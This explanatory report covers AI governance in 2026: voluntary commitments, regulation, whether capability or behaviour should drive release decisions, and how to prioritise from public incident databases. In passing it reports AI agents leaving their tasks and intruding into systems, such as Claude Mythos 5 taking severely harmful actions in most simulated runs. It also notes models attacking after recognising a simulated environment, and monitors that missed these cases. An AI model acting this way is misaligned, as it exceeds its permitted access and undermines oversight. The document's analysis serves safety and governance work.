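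Both companies have promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for longer than a single investigation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed to this in September, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could have read the transcripts in May, when the message board was new. But the companies offered this access and can presumably withdraw it, so evaluators have the same reason as METR to avoid discouraging their hosts.

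In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is also voluntary and no court can enforce it. Companies can't withdraw from an audit law in Illinois, or from the inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, which an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Neither the law nor the inquiry replaces the duty to report incidents under European and Californian law. Companies must tell officials about an event under that duty, but reporting it does not by itself stop a run.

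Members of Congress can ask companies awkward questions in public, which sometimes works faster. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught its intrusions. That was a fair criticism of the systems Anthropic had then. Its new live monitors catch replays of the incidents, but its new offline monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 case.

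### Has attention moved from capability to behaviour?

OpenAI's record this autumn is the best evidence that a model's behaviour now affects the company's decisions about it. The company released at least four models at its highest level of cyber capability and withheld one because of how it behaved. The new stopping rule, the list of events that staff must escalate, and the alignment evaluation before wider internal use also depend on behaviour. Under the rules of early summer, an agent that left its task without doing visible damage could carry on.

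Which models get this attention still depends on their capability, however. OpenAI requires the new monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it applied its strictest security to Astra because of what Astra might be able to do. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a new Preparedness Framework was coming, but in late October Help Net Security still described the April 2025 version as the one that applied to a new release.

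There is a good argument for keeping capability first. The expected harm from a model is roughly the number of tasks it does, times how often it misbehaves, times the average damage when it does. Capability limits that damage. An agent that can't find an unknown software flaw will not break into Hugging Face, even if it disregards its instructions. If one model misbehaves a tenth as often as another but can do a thousand times as much damage each time, its expected harm per task is a hundred times as high.

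Capability is also easier to establish than a rate of misbehaviour, because one success is enough to show it, while the rate depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated the setting of its most serious intrusion, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic admits that it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is, because the newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A company that based its release decisions on such a rate would have to defend both the model and the test used to measure it.

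In a recent proposal, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, go further and suggest limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood what it was doing. On this view, good behaviour in tests would not be enough, because people could no longer judge whether it was good.

But the two approaches also depend on each other in the proposal. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, so capability is not always easy to measure either. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show mainly that it can monitor the model. The model's capability would therefore determine when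 the developer has to provide evidence about oversight and behaviour.

This division of labour seems the most sensible, and it is close to what OpenAI now does. A capability threshold becomes less informative once most new models are above it. OpenAI reports that Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work at a tenth of the price per token. If customers then give Terra ten times as many tasks, it would have to misbehave a tenth as often per task to cause the same number of failures. Both models are at the Critical level, which does not show whether it does.

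The claim is weaker on who answers for the behaviour. Most of the new duties are promises that a company made to itself and can drop. In February 2026, before any of the summer's incidents became public, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a careful company that stops alone may only let a less careful one go ahead. But the pledge would then lapse when competition is closest, which is probably when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

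Anthropic stopped some of its work in August without the pledge, and OpenAI paused twice, so the companies can act responsibly without an outside obligation. But they stopped for weeks at a time, after public embarrassment and under pressure from Congress and regulators. It is unclear whether they would stop for several months while a rival was ahead. OpenAI seems to recognise this difficulty, because it argues that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind. However, its proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits, and its plan for international standards would not automatically bring licensing or mandatory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

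OpenAI could make itself more accountable without waiting for a law. Before it tests its next model, it could publish the maximum rates of unauthorised action and inaccurate reporting it will accept for release, and have an outside evaluator run the tests. If the model exceeded those rates, the public would know, and executives who wanted to release it anyway would have to explain why.

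## Setting priorities from many incidents

Regulators and developers learn of more incidents than they can investigate or turn into tests, so they have to decide which kinds to work on first. Several public collections list incidents, but the number of entries in a category is an imperfect guide to priority because it depends on how journalists, volunteers and software find cases, and on how many people use each product, as well as on how dangerous the product is.

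### Three collections of incidents

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit mostly news articles, and human editors group those about the same event under one numbered entry. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents there in spring 2026. The archive had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit what they happen to read, so a small group's reading habits largely determine what the archive covers. By the end of July the numbering had reached 1618, according to Atherton (2026), and the entry for the German wiki is number 1668.

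The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-November the OECD website showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined.

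The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's cases by severity, cause, type of risk and risk level under the EU AI Act. It does not collect incident reports itself. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented the first version as a proof of concept. The AIID already hosted several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has applied any of them to the whole archive. Mylius told TIME that trends are very difficult to see without such classification, because the archive mixes technologies as different as driverless cars and chatbots.

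In mid-September, the OECD website showed about 17,629 entries in the monitor. By mid-November, the monitor had gained about 1,300 more, or about 23 a day. The AIID added 148 entries from May to July, or fewer than two a day. Both sources are respected, and a politician could cite either rate.

### How well language models classify incidents

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of the tracker's method. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label for each. Eight language models classified the same incidents using the same instructions, and MIT compared their answers with the agreed labels.

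For ordered scales, such as severity, MIT measured agreement with a score on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two humans scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. These low scores matter to anyone using the tracker's severity ratings, because even experts who read the same reports often disagreed about how bad an incident was.

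Several models matched or beat the human score on severity, cause and broad type of risk. The models did worst on the EU risk level, where four of the eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.2, scored below zero. MIT asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 reached the human score on all five classification schemes. But the clarifications came from mistakes on the same 10 incidents, so this result may overstate how well it would do on new ones. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for a fairer check.

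The human score is also easier to beat than it looks. Suppose each reviewer independently gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two reviewers will then agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that is also right 80% of the time will match a correct final label in 80% of cases, so it appears to beat the reviewers by 12 points even though it is no better than they are. With only 10 incidents, a single changed answer also moves some of the scores by 10 points.

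When MIT repeated the question, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the least consistent model. A consistent model can still be wrong, but this matters less for tracking trends, because an error that stays the same from year to year partly cancels out. Switching models would make new classifications hard to compare with old ones, so MIT intends to reclassify the whole archive when it changes models.

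### Why raw counts mislead

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident has to pass six filters before it enters a public archive. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The archive must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. If each filter let through 70% of the incidents that reached it, only about 12% would pass all six. Some incidents are also more likely to be missed than others. A shocking chatbot answer in English can go viral within hours, while a credit-scoring system that penalises certain neighbourhoods in a country with little English-language press may never appear in an archive, even if it harms far more people.

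**Press attention** also affects when incidents become known. The public learned of Anthropic's intrusions only in the summer of 2026, so a chart by publication date would show a sudden increase in incidents then, though some had happened months earlier.

The OECD's monitor can list the same death twice, because it groups articles over a rolling four-day window and a court hearing may come months later. It also picks up general articles about trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

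Incidents can appear to surge when editors catch up on older reports. The AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 entries from May to July, compared with 108 from November to January (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Part of the later batch came from this backlog, and the batch includes a cluster of cases from Kosovo. A single entry can also represent one victim or many thousands. The AIID's 12 entries for 2025 that matched on chatbots and self-harm represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost entirely because two of them summarised many cases.

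Percentages avoid some of these problems but introduce others. MIT reports that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud and manipulation rose. Capability and robustness failures could still have become more common. If they went from 50 of 100 incidents to 90 of 300, their share would fall from 50% to 30% while their number rose by 80%.

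The OECD measures incidents as a share of all AI news. It says on its website that this share has fallen, but describes it as stable in a presentation. An increase in stories about AI investment would lower the share without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining attention. This is useful as long as readers don't treat attention as a measure of harm.

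### Separating harm from exposure

Even a perfect count of incidents would tend to rise as more people used AI, so Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure (the opportunities for harm) separately from the harm itself. They start with a question in a fixed format that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period.

Driverless cars are the clearest case, because American companies must report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles. The rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

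The crash figures come from a regulator, but the mileage is partly guesswork. Mengesha and colleagues scaled up published mileage figures from Waymo, the largest operator, using two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only the 49% estimate gives a 2025 rate of about 4.4, and using only the 68% estimate gives about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the improvement holds under either estimate.

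The direction of the two trends places each problem in one of four categories:

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Receding: continue the current approach |

These categories describe the direction of a problem but not its size. A "mitigating" problem can still harm more people each year, as driverless cars do according to these figures, and a "receding" one may still be large.

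The framework is less convincing when applied to chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in an estimated 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, so the framework classifies the problem as "mitigating". When the researchers varied their estimates at random to allow for error, this classification had a weight of only 59%, and "unclassifiable" had 32%.

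The estimate of 4 million bad responses is likely far too high, because it comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately hard conversations. Those tests could also exaggerate the improvement, since conversations chosen because an older model failed on them make that model look worse than it was. The researchers also assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Responses have plausibly become safer, but the figures are too weak to show by how much.

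Mengesha and colleagues decline to answer some questions, including one about AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. The telecoms company Verizon counted 117 known data breaches at these firms one year and 50 the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the size of the firm in most of the sector's breaches. Nobody knows how many attacks were attempted either, because attackers don't announce their attempts and companies seldom report the ones that fail.

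### Comparing two products

Suppose a regulator has received 40 reports in a year about a general chatbot with 400 million users, and 10 about a medical assistant with 20 million. The chatbot has four times as many reports, but the medical assistant has five times the rate:

| | Chatbot | Medical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 400 million | 20 million |
| Reported rate per million users | 0.1 | 0.5 |
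| Assumed share of incidents reported | 5% | 50% |
| Estimated actual incidents | 800 | 20 |
| Estimated actual rate per million users | 2 | 1 |

A fivefold difference with these numbers is unlikely to be due to chance, but under-reporting could explain it, as the lower half of the table shows. A reporting share of 5% is realistic for ordinary consumers. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Hospital staff, by contrast, may have a duty to record mistakes and a system for doing so. If the assistant's incidents are ten times as likely to reach the regulator as the chatbot's, the chatbot's actual incident rate is twice the assistant's.

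The order reverses if the medical assistant's incidents are more than five times as likely to be reported as the chatbot's, so the regulator only has to judge whether a gap that large is plausible, rather than know either reporting share exactly. It could survey a sample of users of both products and ask whether they had experienced a problem and whether they had told anyone.

The choice of unit can also reverse the order. The medical assistant's reported rate per user is five times the chatbot's, but if its average user opens it ten times as often, its rate per session is half the chatbot's. Sessions are probably the better unit for a harm that can occur at each use. For agents, which may work for minutes or for days, hours of running time or number of actions would be better still. Developers have all these figures, but outsiders usually have only the number of users.

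### What incident reports show about compliance

A public archive might also show whether companies follow the rules after they release an AI system. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tested this on 480 incidents from the AIID, dated 2020 to 2026. They started with 1,365 records and removed cases such as scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They used automated analysis, based largely on keywords, to look for signs that companies had met nine provisions from the EU AI Act, the GDPR (Europe's data protection law) and a voluntary American framework published by NIST.

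In 77.1% of the 480 incidents, the researchers found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Companies recalled, suspended or withdrew the system in 57.5% of cases, though mostly after the harm had occurred. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents, and the rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits.

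But a reporter covering a wrongful arrest has no particular reason to mention whether a company monitored its software. Missing evidence is therefore weak grounds for calling a company non-compliant, as Mumtaz and colleagues partly acknowledge. They also treat missing evidence differently from one law to another. For the GDPR, they put 92.2% of the applicable cases in a separate category for insufficient evidence, so the difference in results between the two laws may come as much from how they coded the cases as from what the companies did. The EU adopted the AI Act only in 2024, and the NIST framework is voluntary, so many of these companies had no legal duty to follow either.

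Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of internally detected incidents, compared with 5.3% of the others. They warn that companies with internal monitoring may simply be better run. A more basic problem is that they used the method of detection as one of their two signs of compliance. An incident that a company found through its own monitoring is by definition evidence of monitoring, so a large gap was almost guaranteed.

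The finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents also reflects what gets into the archive more than what companies detect, since a fault that staff find and fix quietly rarely reaches a newspaper. By contrast, in a study of company records on generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, humans reported 38.3% of incidents, which suggests that automated monitors caught most of the rest. Those were faults in a running service, which are easier to detect automatically than discrimination or bad advice. Still, a regulator who wants to know whether companies monitor their systems will learn more by asking for their monitoring records than by consulting the archive.

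### What aviation and medicine had

Older industries also rely on incomplete reports, yet they have used them to find dangers that testing missed. Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 systems. Incomplete reports have been useful partly because these industries protect people who report mistakes and combine mandatory and voluntary reporting.

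Setting priorities also involves sorting and analysing the reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labels a drug reaction by how serious it was, whether it was already known, and whether the drug caused it. A serious new reaction can then stand out among thousands of familiar ones. AI incident archives could easily add a label for whether a failure is new.

Outside researchers do some of the best work. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, academics investigated cases of harm from cancer drugs and anticoagulants and found reactions that clinical trials and ordinary reporting had missed. Their findings led to changes in drug labels. The FDA also publishes its database of drug reactions, so anybody can search it for patterns.

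Researchers can look for a drug's possible side effects without knowing how many people took it, by comparing the reports about different drugs. If liver failure makes up 3% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about others, the first drug deserves a closer look. Researchers could do the same for AI by comparing, say, the share of reports about each coding agent that involve deleted data. Publicity would distort the comparison, because a famous deletion prompts other people to report theirs, but this would be an easy way to choose what to investigate. Reports would need to name the model and version, which news articles often don't.

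AI lacks several conditions that made these systems work. The first condition Gailmard and colleagues list is data on exposure, such as how much people use a model or how often they make a given kind of request. People also have to recognise that something went wrong. A pilot knows when another aircraft came too close, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may blame the illness for the harm.

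Drugs and aircraft also change slowly. Ten years of reports about one drug concern the same molecule, but a report filed last spring about a chatbot may concern a model that is no longer in use. An AI regulator has to find patterns within months, from fewer reports and often with fewer staff. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed, had a budget of $10 million for 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic.

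### Frequent small harms and rare severe ones

Suppose a fault in a popular coding agent costs 100,000 customers $200 each every year, for a total of $20 million. Another fault has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $5 billion, which averages $50 million a year, more than twice as much. But there is a 90% chance that the second fault will cause no accident in ten years, so an incident archive covering those years would probably contain many cases of the first fault and none of the second.

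The comparison depends heavily on the 1% chance. At 0.1%, the average loss would be $5 million, a quarter of the loss from the common fault, and at 5% it would be $250 million. Counting past accidents can't establish the true chance, since ten years without one are consistent with an annual chance as high as 26%. Regulators and developers have to estimate the chance from near misses, capability tests and simulated incidents, and they should say how uncertain the estimate is.

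A developer should choose its next piece of work by how much harm it would prevent, so the larger problem doesn't always come first. If $1 million would halve the losses from the common fault, it would save $10 million a year. If the same money would reduce the chance of the accident by a tenth, it would save $5 million on average. The developer should therefore spend the first $1 million on the common fault, but a second million spent there may achieve very little.

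Averages also leave out things people reasonably care about. An accident that kills people or can't be undone may deserve more weight than an equal loss spread over many customers, especially if the victims never chose to use the product. A company worth $1 billion also has too little reason to prevent a $5 billion accident, because it can't lose more than it owns. Developers have a commercial reason to fix frequent faults, since customers will complain and may leave. Regulators should therefore put more of their effort into rare disasters and into harms to people who aren't customers, such as the victims of sexualised deepfakes.

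One objection to setting priorities from incidents is that vivid cases draw effort away from risks that have not yet produced any. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, might not appear in any archive until after an attack. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their framework will not identify new kinds of harm. Gailmard and colleagues, who recommend that mandatory reports begin with severe events, have nearly the opposite worry. They admit that this could direct scarce resources towards more speculative harms, and they stress that existing harms such as bias still matter.

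Vivid incidents do draw people away from other work, as the objection says. After July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put a great deal of effort into keeping agents off the internet, and some of the engineers involved would otherwise have been working on something else. But a vivid incident can also lead to protection against risks that have not yet caused harm. In the 1930s more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before they marketed a drug. This protected people from dangers that nobody had yet encountered, which a ban on that one product would not have done.

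AI regulators could likewise look for the general rule that would have prevented an incident, as well as the specific repair. They could also reserve part of their budget, perhaps a fifth, for risks that have not yet caused incidents. The share would be somewhat arbitrary, but staff working on those risks would not have to compete for money with work on the latest incident in the news.
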